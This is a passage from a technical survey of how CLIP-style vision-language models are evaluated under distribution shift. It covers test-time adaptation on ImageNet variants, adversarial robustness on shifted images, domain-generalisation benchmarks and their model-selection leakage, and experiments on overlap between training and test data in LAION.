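TDA raises the average by 6.7 points, with gains of 12.2 points on ImageNet-A, 6.3 on ImageNet-R, 4.4 on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.8 on ImageNet-V2. Almost half of the average gain comes from ImageNet-A, and without it the average gain would be 4.8 points. ImageNet-A is also the smallest of the four datasets, so the plain average gives each of its images nearly seven times the weight of an ImageNet-Sketch image. If every image counted equally, TDA's gain would be about 5.5 points.

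MCP++ outperforms TDA by 1.5 points on average, and more than 60% of that lead comes from ImageNet-Sketch. It scores slightly lower than TDA on ImageNet-A. Two methods with similar averages can therefore do well on different datasets.

CoOp gains most on ImageNet-V2, the variant closest to its training images. Its 3.3-point gain there improves relative robustness, but CoOp also gains 4.8 points on ImageNet. The line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts that a gain of that size should bring 5.3 points on ImageNet-V2, so CoOp's effective robustness falls from 7.0 points to 5.0. MCP++ falls to 5.3 for the same reason, TPT stays at 7.1, and TDA rises to 7.7. Most of these methods raise CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, but raise it on ImageNet-V2 by slightly less than the trend predicts.

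The low CLIP baseline also makes the gains look larger. CLIP averages 57.2% in the table, but Wang and colleagues report scores that average 59.6% for the same encoder with 80 prompts per class, slightly above CoOp and without any training. Chen and colleagues describe MCP++ as averaging several text descriptions per class, so more than two of its 8.2 points could come from better wording instead of the caches. The comparison would be cleaner if every method started from the same prompts.

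MCP++ also weights its three sources of evidence, using the best combination found by a search on each task. Such a search normally needs labels. If those labels came from the variants, the method used more information than the term "test-time adaptation" suggests. Small leads also deserve caution because the sampling error of a four-variant average is about 0.4 points either way, larger than the 0.3 points that separate MCP++ from its simpler version, MCP.

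### Attacking the variants' images

A shift test and an attack test can be combined. The tester takes images from the shifted distribution $T$ and attacks each one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y]$$

Attacking images from these variants tests whether a defence trained on photographs also works on drawings and unusual views. Accuracy under attack cannot exceed the model's clean accuracy on the same images, so a low score may reflect the shift, the attack or both. Reporting the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack helps separate the two effects.

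Xing and colleagues used this test in April 2026 to ask whether adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a model overfit to ImageNet. Their method, AdvFLYP, replaces ImageNet with one million image-text pairs from the web and keeps CLIP's original training objective. In each batch, the attack changes the images so that they match other captions better than their own, and training then restores the match. Two further loss terms limit how far the model's embeddings and probabilities drift. The table compares AdvFLYP with PMG-AFT, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet. All models use ViT-B/32, and the attack is ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

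| Model | ImageNet: clean / robust | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.8 / 1.1 | 65.1 / 6.3 | 29.7 / 0.1 | 39.5 / 5.1 | 33.3 / 0.1 |
| PMG-AFT | 61.7 / 39.4 | 59.9 / 41.0 | 12.3 / 3.0 | 36.9 / 25.1 | 21.5 / 9.6 |
| AdvFLYP | 52.4 / 31.2 | 60.4 / 42.5 | 13.3 / 4.0 | 37.1 / 25.4 | 22.4 / 10.7 |

PMG-AFT's robust accuracy is eight points higher than AdvFLYP's on ImageNet, but AdvFLYP's is higher on all four variants, by an average of one point.

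Xing and colleagues also argue that PMG-AFT's robustness transfers poorly, because it gains less on the variants than on ImageNet. The share of clean accuracy that PMG-AFT keeps under attack only partly supports this. It is 64% on ImageNet, 68% on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, 45% on ObjectNet and 24% on ImageNet-A. The smaller gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are expected from the model's lower clean accuracy there. Robustness learned from ordinary photographs transferred better to drawings and paintings than to photographs of objects in unusual positions.

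PMG-AFT's clean accuracy is two points higher than CLIP's on ImageNet, but it is 12 points lower on ObjectNet, and on ImageNet-A it drops from CLIP's 29.7% to 12.3%. The paper suggests that PMG-AFT has partly memorised ImageNet's distribution. That may explain the gain on ImageNet, but it doesn't explain the losses well, because AdvFLYP loses nearly as much on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet without training on ImageNet. Adversarial fine-tuning itself seems to make models worse at recognising difficult photographs.

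A stronger attack can reveal differences between defences that perform similarly on ImageNet. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports the following scores under AutoAttack at 4/255 for three models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Method | ImageNet: clean / robust | Sketch | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3 / 32.8 | 31.8 / 14.3 | 51.9 / 25.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.6 / 30.1 | 31.7 / 14.8 | 50.9 / 24.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 83.4 / 31.1 | 42.3 / 3.2 | 52.4 / 10.9 |

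All three have about the same robust accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy is less than a quarter of the other two's, although its clean accuracy is the highest. Its 31.1% on ImageNet therefore depends on the images resembling its training set. A test with only attacks or only distribution shift would not have shown this.

Malik and colleagues ran the combined test on test-time defences in August 2026. They averaged the results over ImageNet and the four variants in the usual protocol. As before, they used ViT-B/32, ten steps of PGD and an attacker unaware of the defence. SS-TPT tunes the prompt for each image, while DOC and MAC are newer forms of TTC's counterattack.

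| Defence | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 35.6 | 24.1 | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| DOC | 35.7 | 33.2 | 22.4 | 4.2 |
| MAC | 47.5 | 15.7 | 23.0 | 5.0 |
| SS-TPT | 50.7 | 39.8 | 26.0 | 10.4 |
| AOM | 39.1 | 40.5 | 31.3 | 6.8 |
| Defend-CLIP | 43.6 | 34.7 | 28.4 | 4.2 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 45.8 | 41.3 | 43.0 | 41.8 |

Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the allowed perturbation grows, but some of these scores do, as some did on the 12 datasets without a deliberate shift. AOM is more accurate under attack at 1/255 than on clean images, and MAC and ReACT-CLIP are both more accurate at 4/255 than at 1/255.

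The shift affects some defences more than others. At 4/255, ReACT-CLIP keeps 93% of its clean accuracy on the earlier 12 datasets and 94% here, while AOM drops from 98% to 80%. ReACT-CLIP may hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of picture because, unlike AOM, it sets the amount of noise for each image.

TTC's problem is with clean images. Undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 averages about 52% on these five datasets in the 2024 benchmark, or somewhat less with a single prompt, so TTC seems to lower clean accuracy by around 15 points, compared with four on the 12 datasets. TTC's noise check uses the same threshold for every image. If noise affects clean drawings or odd photographs differently from ordinary images, TTC will treat many of them as attacked and alter them unnecessarily. Measuring accuracy on each variant and the share of clean images that trigger the defence would show whether this is the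 cause.

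## Multi-domain datasets and transfer between datasets

Other datasets include the distribution shift within a single collection. Every image has a class label and a domain label, and the domains share the same classes, so researchers can fine-tune a model on some domains and test it on another. Most papers use some or all of the five datasets below. The counts are from *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026).

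| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09 | 5 | 10,729 |
| Office-Home | Art, clipart, product, real-world | 65 | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera locations L38, L43, L46, L100 | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 |

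In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, a domain is mostly a visual style. VLCS contains only photographs, and its domains are the four older datasets they came from, which differ in how their pictures were collected. TerraIncognita's images come from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically, and each domain is one location.

Image counts differ slightly between papers. *CrossFlowDG* (2026) gives 24,330 images for TerraIncognita, and *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses only 7,510 images from VLCS. DomainNet has 91% of the images in the table, but papers usually weight all five datasets equally in the average.

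### Leaving one domain out

The standard protocol trains a separate model for each test domain. For PACS, the tester fine-tunes on photos, paintings and cartoons, tests on sketches, and then repeats this with each of the other three domains left out. If $A_i$ is the accuracy on domain $i$ after training on all the others, the score for $N$ domains is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software package that implements this protocol, because earlier papers had used different networks and tuning procedures. The paper compared nine algorithms on the five datasets and two sets of altered MNIST digits, which took 45,900 training runs. The simplest algorithm, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training domains and minimises the average loss without using the domain labels. No other algorithm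 beat ERM's average by more than one point. The published version extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms, with the same result.

### How model selection leaks the test domain

Every algorithm has settings to choose, such as the learning rate. Testers normally choose them using validation images that resemble the test images, but here such images would have to come from the domain that is supposed to be unseen. DomainBed offers three rules:

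1. Set aside a fifth of each training domain and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on those images.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrain on all of them.
3. Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on a fifth of the test domain. This is called oracle selection.

The table gives ERM's accuracy (%) with a ResNet-50 under each rule.

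| Images used to choose settings | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
| Omitted training domain | 83.3 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 46.2 | 40.8 |
| Test domain (oracle) | 87.1 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 52.7 | 41.6 |

On TerraIncognita, oracle selection adds 5.5 points over the first rule. Under the first rule, the best and worst of the nine algorithms differ by only 3.2 points, so researchers who tuned their own method on the test domain, but not the baselines, could report a large improvement without a better algorithm. The final score comes from the other four-fifths of the test domain, so the gain is not just luck with particular images. The chosen settings do suit that location, but someone installing a camera at a new site could not know which settings would suit it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider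 oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and ask researchers who use it to say so.

Some leakage is possible even under the first rule. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can use test results to choose which range of settings to search, then run the official procedure within that range. They propose testing each trained model on several unseen domains, because settings that suit one domain by chance are less likely to suit all of them. On three domains of DomainNet, oracle selection raised average accuracy by 0.82 points when it could choose different settings for each test domain, and by 0.53 when it had to use the same settings for all three. On NICO++, whose domains are contexts such as grass and water, the gain fell from 1.26 points to 0.72 for one group of three domains and from 0.49 to 0.10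 for another.

### CLIP's scores and those of adapted models

CLIP can classify these images without fine-tuning. *SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026) compares zero-shot CLIP with adapted versions, with results in percent. The first row, from DomainBed, gives the 2020 results for a network without language training.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
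| ResNet-50, ERM | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 | 57.5 | 70.2 |
| CLIP, CoOp | 96.0 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 47.0 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| CLIP, ERM | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 76.7 |
| CLIPood | 97.3 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| Diverse Text Prompts | 97.0 | 84.8 | 87.7 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 79.2 |
| SHED | 97.6 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 79.4 |

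SHED tries to remove style from the comparison between image and text. During training, it subtracts each domain's average image embedding from the image embeddings in that domain, and subtracts the average text embedding over all classes from each text embedding. The domain is unknown at test time, so SHED uses phrases for many styles to estimate possible averages and gives more weight to those that fit the image.

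Zero-shot CLIP beats the fine-tuned ResNet-50 by 4 to 16 points on four datasets but trails it by 14 points on TerraIncognita. TerraIncognita also accounts for 63% of SHED's average gain over zero-shot CLIP. SHED gains 29.1 points on this dataset and plain ERM gains 27.5, so most of the improvement comes from training on labelled camera-trap images rather than from SHED's method.

The ERM baseline varies a lot between papers. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) report an ERM average of 65.5% on the same five datasets, 11 points lower than Gan and Wei do. They started from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on different web images, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because OpenCLIP's zero-shot average is slightly higher than CLIP's. MIRO, which keeps the fine-tuned model's features close to the original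 ones, averages 75.0% in their paper and 73.7% in Gan and Wei's, so it beats ERM by 9.5 points in the first and trails it by 3.0 in the second.

### Which datasets still have room for improvement

To estimate how high scores could go, Teterwak and colleagues also trained a reference model on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
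|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 97.0 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 33.2 | 59.5 |
| Best adapted model | 97.2 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 58.5 | 63.6 |
| Also trained on the test domain | 97.2 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 70.4 |

PACS leaves almost no room for improvement. The October 2026 test-time paper reports 98.4% for zero-shot CLIP with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, higher than any fine-tuned model in Gan and Wei's table. On Office-Home, the best adapted model scores higher than the reference in the last row, so the reference is not a strict upper limit. Ordinary fine-tuning can destroy useful features, even when the training data include the test domain.

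The VLCS average combines one solved domain with three harder ones. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, zero-shot ViT-L/14 scores 100% on Caltech, 84.9% on PASCAL, 71.7% on LabelMe and 66.4% on SUN. Averaging predictions over eight views of each image raises accuracy on SUN to 77.8% but slightly lowers it on LabelMe. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to wrong labels. Teterwak and colleagues found many wrong labels among images whose embeddings were far from those of their label text, so they discarded 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet.

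DomainNet's average also hides large differences. SHED scores 85.8% on real photographs and 21.3% on quickdraw, which consists of rough doodles.

TerraIncognita has by far the largest gap, at 34 points. The reference model scores 92.4%, so the animals are recognisable in most of the pictures, and the difficulty is in applying what a model learned at three locations to a fourth.

Li, Khoee and Yu (2025), in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, sort the training images into three clusters by style, learn a prompt for each and blend the resulting text embeddings to suit each test image. Their method reaches 47.7% on TerraIncognita with ViT-B/16, against 34.0% for zero-shot CLIP. Picking a prompt that gives the right answer, whenever one exists, would raise the score by 12.1 points, compared with only 3.0 points on Office-Home. They suggest that some prompts work well on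 TerraIncognita's infrared night images and others fail badly, so blending them can produce a wrong answer even when one prompt alone would give the right one.

Part of the 12.1 points would be luck, since three guesses are more likely to include the right class than one. Even with all 12.1 points, the method would score 59.7%, just below the 60.9% that Gan and Wei report for ERM. If the frozen image encoder represents two species alike in a dark, grainy picture, prompt learning can do little to distinguish them.

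### What "held out" means after web pretraining

Let $D$ be the whole dataset and $D_i$ the test domain. The protocol describes the training data as $D \setminus D_i$, meaning everything except the test domain. For CLIP, the training data are really

$$W \cup (D \setminus D_i)$$

where $W$ is its web training data. Removing the sketches of PACS from fine-tuning does not remove sketches from $W$. A high score on sketches may therefore mean only that fine-tuning on photos, paintings and cartoons did not spoil an ability that CLIP already had. Methods that change the model very little have an advantage in such a test.

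The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that pretraining makes it hard to call anything zero-shot. It also calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory, because researchers look at the supposedly unseen domain every time they evaluate a method. However, in controlled training runs, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that adding a domain to CLIP's training data did not always help with classes missing from that domain.

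The same problem already affected networks pretrained on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole ResNet-50 with training only its last layer, which relies more on the pretrained features. Training only the last layer was better on Office-Home (67.9% to 65.5%) and slightly better on PACS photos (97.7% to 97.4%), but far worse on PACS sketches (45.9% to 77.1%). Using the pretrained features as they were worked best where the test images resembled ImageNet. When the network started from features learned without labels, using MoCo-v2, full fine-tuning was better on Office-Home, 57.3% to 43.4%.

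They therefore recommend starting from such features or from random weights. This gives a cleaner test of what an algorithm learns from the training domains, but it excludes CLIP, which learned from captions.

### Revised tests for pretrained models

Teterwak and colleagues keep the pretrained model and instead divide the test images by the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and that of its correct label's text, measured before any fine-tuning. Images scoring from 0.21 to 0.40 count as well aligned, and those from 0.15 to 0.21 as poorly aligned. They exclude images above 0.40, which often contain the class name in writing, and images below 0.15, which are often mislabelled.

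CLIPood, the best single method, averages 84.7% on the well-aligned images and 57.1% on the poorly aligned ones, while the reference model trained on all domains scores 91.0% and 75.8%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on pretrained features and learn few new features that generalise.

Much of this gap comes from TerraIncognita. Over all five datasets, CLIPood trails the reference by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Without TerraIncognita, it trails by 0.4 and 7.6. The split is also partly circular, because an image that is highly similar to its correct label is already likely to be classified correctly zero-shot. It is more informative that fine-tuning on other domains does not close the gap.

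Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP forget the DomainNet dataset. They trained the model's image encoder until a small classifier could no longer tell DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. They then fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Existing fine-tuning methods did worse the more a dataset differed from ImageNet.

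The model forgot only part of DomainNet and still recognised 73.3% of its real photographs. Compared with a model that had only the ordinary training, it was on average 9.1 points less accurate across DomainNet's six domains and 4.2 points less accurate across the 33 other datasets. Its later failures may therefore reflect general damage as well as unfamiliar images.

Other studies vary the information available about the test domain. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) trains on one domain and supplies a written description of the target, such as night-time driving in snow. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no training images from other domains. Its method learns a range of styles from text alone, then selects and adjusts one for each unlabelled test image, which makes it a form of test-time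 adaptation.

### New classes and new datasets

Research on prompt learning uses two companion tests, which ask whether a prompt learned on some classes still works for others.

| Test | Classes at test time | Kind of image at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one domain out | Same as in fine-tuning | New |
| Base-to-new | New | Same as in fine-tuning |
| Cross-dataset | Mostly new | Often new |

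In the base-to-new test, the tester divides a dataset's classes into two halves, base and new, and learns a prompt from a few labelled images of each base class. The tester then uses the same prompt with the names of the new classes to classify their images. The score is the harmonic mean $H = 2BN/(B+N)$, where $B$ is the accuracy on unseen images of base classes and $N$ is the accuracy on new classes. Some attack papers combine clean and robust accuracy in the same way.

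Suppose zero-shot CLIP scores 70% on the base classes and 74% on the new ones, and a learned prompt scores 82% and 64%. The learned prompt has the higher ordinary mean, 73% to 72%, but the harmonic mean is 71.9% for both, so its 12-point gain on the base classes only just makes up for its 10-point loss on the new ones. This pattern suggests that the prompt has become specialised to its training classes. CoCoOp, a successor to CoOp, addresses this by generating part of the prompt from each image.

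In the usual version of the test, the model classifies images of new classes by choosing only among the new class names. The test therefore does not penalise a prompt that makes CLIP favour the base classes, although this bias would cause errors for a user who needs all the classes. The classes are also new only to the prompt. For example, CLIP's training data probably included captioned photographs of most of the breeds in Oxford Pets, so the test measures whether prompt learning preserves CLIP's existing ability to recognise them.

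In the cross-dataset test, researchers train a prompt on ImageNet and apply it unchanged to ten other datasets. Nine of them, including Stanford Cars, DTD and EuroSAT, also appear in the attack tests. The tenth, UCF101, contains video frames of human actions. Both the classes and the images differ from ImageNet's, so a low score on EuroSAT could come from the land-use labels or the satellite view.

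The larger test by Son and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar class names predict the change in accuracy better than unfamiliar images do. They measured separately how unfamiliar each of the 33 datasets' images and class names were relative to ImageNet, and compared this with the change in accuracy after fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. The correlation was −0.10 for the images alone, −0.61 for the class names alone and −0.76 for the average of the two. Squared, these correlations mean that the three measures account for about 1%, 37% and 57% of the variation. The images therefore evidently added information once the names were taken into account. The evidence is only suggestive, because the test used 33 datasets and one way of measuring unfamiliar images.

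On the datasets least like ImageNet, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than zero-shot CLIP. CoOp and CLIP-Adapter, which train only a few added parameters, did best there, with gains of around 1–2%.

DomainNet has the same 345 classes in each of six styles, so testers could use it to separate the effect of new classes from the effect of a new style. They could learn a prompt from real photographs of half the classes, then measure accuracy on photographs of the other classes, sketches of the training classes, and sketches of the other classes.

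## Experiments that change the training data

CLIP's high score on ImageNet-Sketch could come from copies of the test images in its web training data, from other sketches in that data, or from an ability to recognise kinds of picture it has never seen. To separate these explanations, some researchers have searched the training data for test images, and others have trained new models on data with particular images removed.

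### Searching for copies

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images from 35 test datasets. For each dataset, they ran a duplicate detector, inspected the closest matches by hand and chose a similarity threshold. They labelled test images above the threshold as overlapping and the rest as clean, then compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole dataset with its accuracy on the clean images.

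They found no overlap for nine datasets, and the median over all 35 was 2.2%. The largest gain in accuracy was 0.6 points, on the bird photographs of Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped. If $o$ is the overlapping share and $A$ stands for accuracy, the gain is

$$A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = o\,(A_{\text{overlap}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

On Birdsnap, CLIP was therefore about $0.6/0.121 \approx 5$ points more accurate on the overlapping images than on the others. At the median overlap of 2.2%, even a 40-point difference would add only 0.9 points to overall accuracy. Overlapping images can explain little of a benchmark score unless the detector missed most of them, and Radford and colleagues say they could not check how many it missed among 400 million images.

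A copy of a test image in the training data also helps only if its caption contains the right answer. Country211 had the largest overlap, 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. The copies' captions often did not mention the location, which this dataset tests.

ObjectNet's photographs were taken after OpenAI had collected CLIP's training data, so no detector is needed to check that data for copies of them. Copies therefore cannot explain CLIP ViT-B/16's small lead on ObjectNet in the 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

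### Why overlap and accuracy can rise together

The overlapping and clean images may differ in ways other than whether CLIP saw them in training. Many of the matches in Kinetics-700, a video dataset, were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20% lower on the overlapping part. In CIFAR-100, low resolution made small birds and planes look like duplicates of other birds and planes. Radford and colleagues warn that subtler differences could hide a real benefit from overlap.

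Wang and colleagues also suspected that CLIP had an advantage only on natural shifts because its training data contained images similar to the test images. OpenAI has not released those data, so the team used YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images, as a substitute. They embedded the images with a CLIP encoder, removed every test image whose cosine similarity to a YFCC100M image passed a threshold, and tested CLIP again. Accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set that gives photographs the textures of paintings. They concluded that overlap could explain CLIP's robustness to natural shifts "at least in part".

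The check does not show that overlap caused the higher accuracy. A clear, typical photograph of a goldfinch is easy to classify and also has many near neighbours on Flickr. Removing such photographs makes the test harder for any model, even one that has never seen a Flickr image. Running the ImageNet-trained models on the same reduced test sets would have helped, because a fall in their accuracy as large as CLIP's would have shown that the removed images were easy.

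The choice of YFCC100M adds to the doubt. YFCC100M and ImageNet-V2 both come from Flickr, so ImageNet-V2 was bound to have more matches there than a synthetic dataset. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP's training data include only a filtered part of YFCC100M, so some matches may be with images that CLIP was not trained on. Wang and colleagues also found copies of ImageNet-V2 images through Google Images, but this proves only that the images are on the web.

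A similarity threshold without human checking can also greatly overstate the number of copies. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (February 2026) searched for overlap between three public training sets and 25,417 retrieval test images. A copy-detection model flagged 1,195 pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping test images. Removing them changed the average Recall@1 of three models by at most 0.02 points.

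### Removing the closest matches

A stronger test is to remove images from the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy it loses. The test images stay the same, so their difficulty cannot explain a change in accuracy. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues ran this experiment on LAION-400M, a public web dataset that others had already used to train an open version of CLIP.

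They first examined the correlation between CLIP's accuracy on test images and those images' similarity to the training data. They measured similarity as the cosine between two images' embeddings from a CLIP encoder, which reflects both content and style. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the ImageNet-Sketch images that had near-exact matches in the training data, but only 35% of those whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38. As with the goldfinch, the drawings with close matches may simply be easier to classify.

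LAION-400M is also far larger than ImageNet, so it will contain closer matches to almost any picture. The fair comparison is with a version of LAION that is no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. They built it as follows:

1. Remove near-duplicates within LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million images (LAION-200M) and costs almost no accuracy.
2. For each test image $t_i$, find its highest similarity $s_i$ to any ImageNet training image.
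3. Remove every LAION image $x$ whose similarity to $t_i$ is greater than $s_i$.
4. Add the ImageNet training images, with captions made from their class names, so that the closest remaining match has a similarity of exactly $s_i$.
5. Train CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on the result.

They repeated this for six test sets separately and once for all six together. The table gives accuracy in percent.

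| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | – | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Pruned against all six | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that dataset by 5.4 points, or 10.8% in relative terms. For ImageNet-R, the relative drop was 4.8%. The other four test sets contain ordinary photographs. Pruning against any one of them removed fewer than 0.4 million images and lowered accuracy on that test set by less than 0.4 points. Drops this small are within the noise, since accuracy on ObjectNet varied by more than a point between runs with no clear relation to what had been removed.

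The drop on ImageNet-Sketch is small compared with CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned CLIP scores 31 points higher, and the unpruned one about 36 points higher. Close matches therefore account for roughly 15% of the advantage.

One result in the table is a clue to what accounts for more of it. Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R as much as pruning against ImageNet-R itself did. The drawings that resemble ImageNet-Sketch images evidently also helped CLIP with paintings, toys and embroidery, even though they cannot have closely matched most of them.

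### Removing a whole style

The 2023 experiment did not test how CLIP performs when trained on no drawings at all, as the researchers acknowledged. That would have required a way to recognise every drawing among 200 million images, and they were unsure what should count as one. For example, a photograph of a tattooed arm contains a drawing.

A partly different team took this on a year later. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, divided images by texture. Photographs and realistic computer graphics, which keep fine texture, count as natural. Sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. Collages, pages of text and other mixed cases are ambiguous. The experiment had five steps:

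1. Label 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand, plus 1,000 from each of 12 test sets.
2. Train classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels to recognise each domain, and set their thresholds so that 98% of the images they accept are correct on a validation set.
3. Run the classifiers on LAION-200M. This gives LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.
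4. Use the same classifiers to remove images of the wrong domain from the test sets.
5. Train CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on LAION-Natural, on random samples of LAION-200M of the same size, and on mixtures of the two new datasets.

Step 4 matters because the test sets also mix domains. In ImageNet-R and several domains of DomainNet, at least 5% of the images come from the opposite domain. A model trained only on photographs can therefore raise its score on a test of renditions by correctly classifying the photographs in it.

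The table shows accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The photograph column averages five of these sets, and the rendition column averages seven. The number of renditions in the random sample is an estimate from the classifiers.

| Training set (57 million images) | Renditions included | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with renditions swapped in | 13 million | 39.0 | 40.8 |
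| LAION-Natural with more swapped in | 16 million | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 4.5 to 7.9 million | 37.0 | 39.6 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP is only 45% as accurate on renditions as when trained on the random sample, but it is slightly more accurate on photographs. On the original, uncleaned test sets, the model trained on LAION-Natural scores 22.0% on renditions, so the photographs hidden in those sets raised its score by about four points.

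Comparing LAION-Natural with the random sample leaves some doubt about the cause, because the classifiers also excluded the ambiguous images, which make up 64% of LAION-200M at the strict thresholds. The mixtures are a better test because the training set stays the same size and no ambiguous images are deliberately added. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions adds 23 points on renditions.

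On the photographic test sets ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, however, the model trained on LAION-Natural has the same effective robustness (accuracy above the trend for ImageNet-trained models) as one trained on LAION-200M. CLIP therefore doesn't need drawings in its training data to handle unusual photographs. The claim that its robustness is an illusion applies to changes of style, and these experiments don't support extending it to the other natural shifts.

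Some ability carries over from photographs to drawings. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. For the best mixture, the paper recommends between one and three natural images per rendition in its text, but a figure caption gives the reverse ratio.

### Why the two experiments agree

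The 2023 paper concluded that similarity between the training and test images explains little of CLIP's performance, while the 2024 paper concluded that CLIP does well on renditions largely because it trained on them. Both conclusions can be true because the experiments removed different images from the training data.

For a test sketch of a cat, the 2023 procedure removes the training images that resemble the sketch more closely than any ImageNet image does, which will mostly be other sketches of cats. It keeps cats drawn in a very different way, and it keeps sketches of teapots and horses unless they resemble some other test image. The 2024 procedure tries to remove all sketches.

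The 2024 paper measured how many renditions remained after the earlier pruning. At the strict threshold, LAION-200M contains at least 7.9% renditions, or about 15.8 million images. The version pruned against all six test sets still contains at least 6.4%, or about 12.0 million. So about three-quarters of the clearly recognisable renditions remained in the data from which the 2023 models learned to classify sketches.

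The measurements from 2023 are therefore still valid, but not the suggestion by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better. For sketches, the relevant part of that diversity was mostly other sketches and similar artwork.

### Does it have to be the same style?

A model trained on paintings and clip art might learn to recognise sketches without seeing any. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tested this in 2025 by training small CLIP models on chosen mixtures of images. All the models trained on photographs, mostly from ImageNet, and the mixtures added images from some of DomainNet's other styles. The test sketches came from a fixed group of classes, but the models had to choose among all of DomainNet's classes.

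| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of all classes, including those tested | 44.3 |

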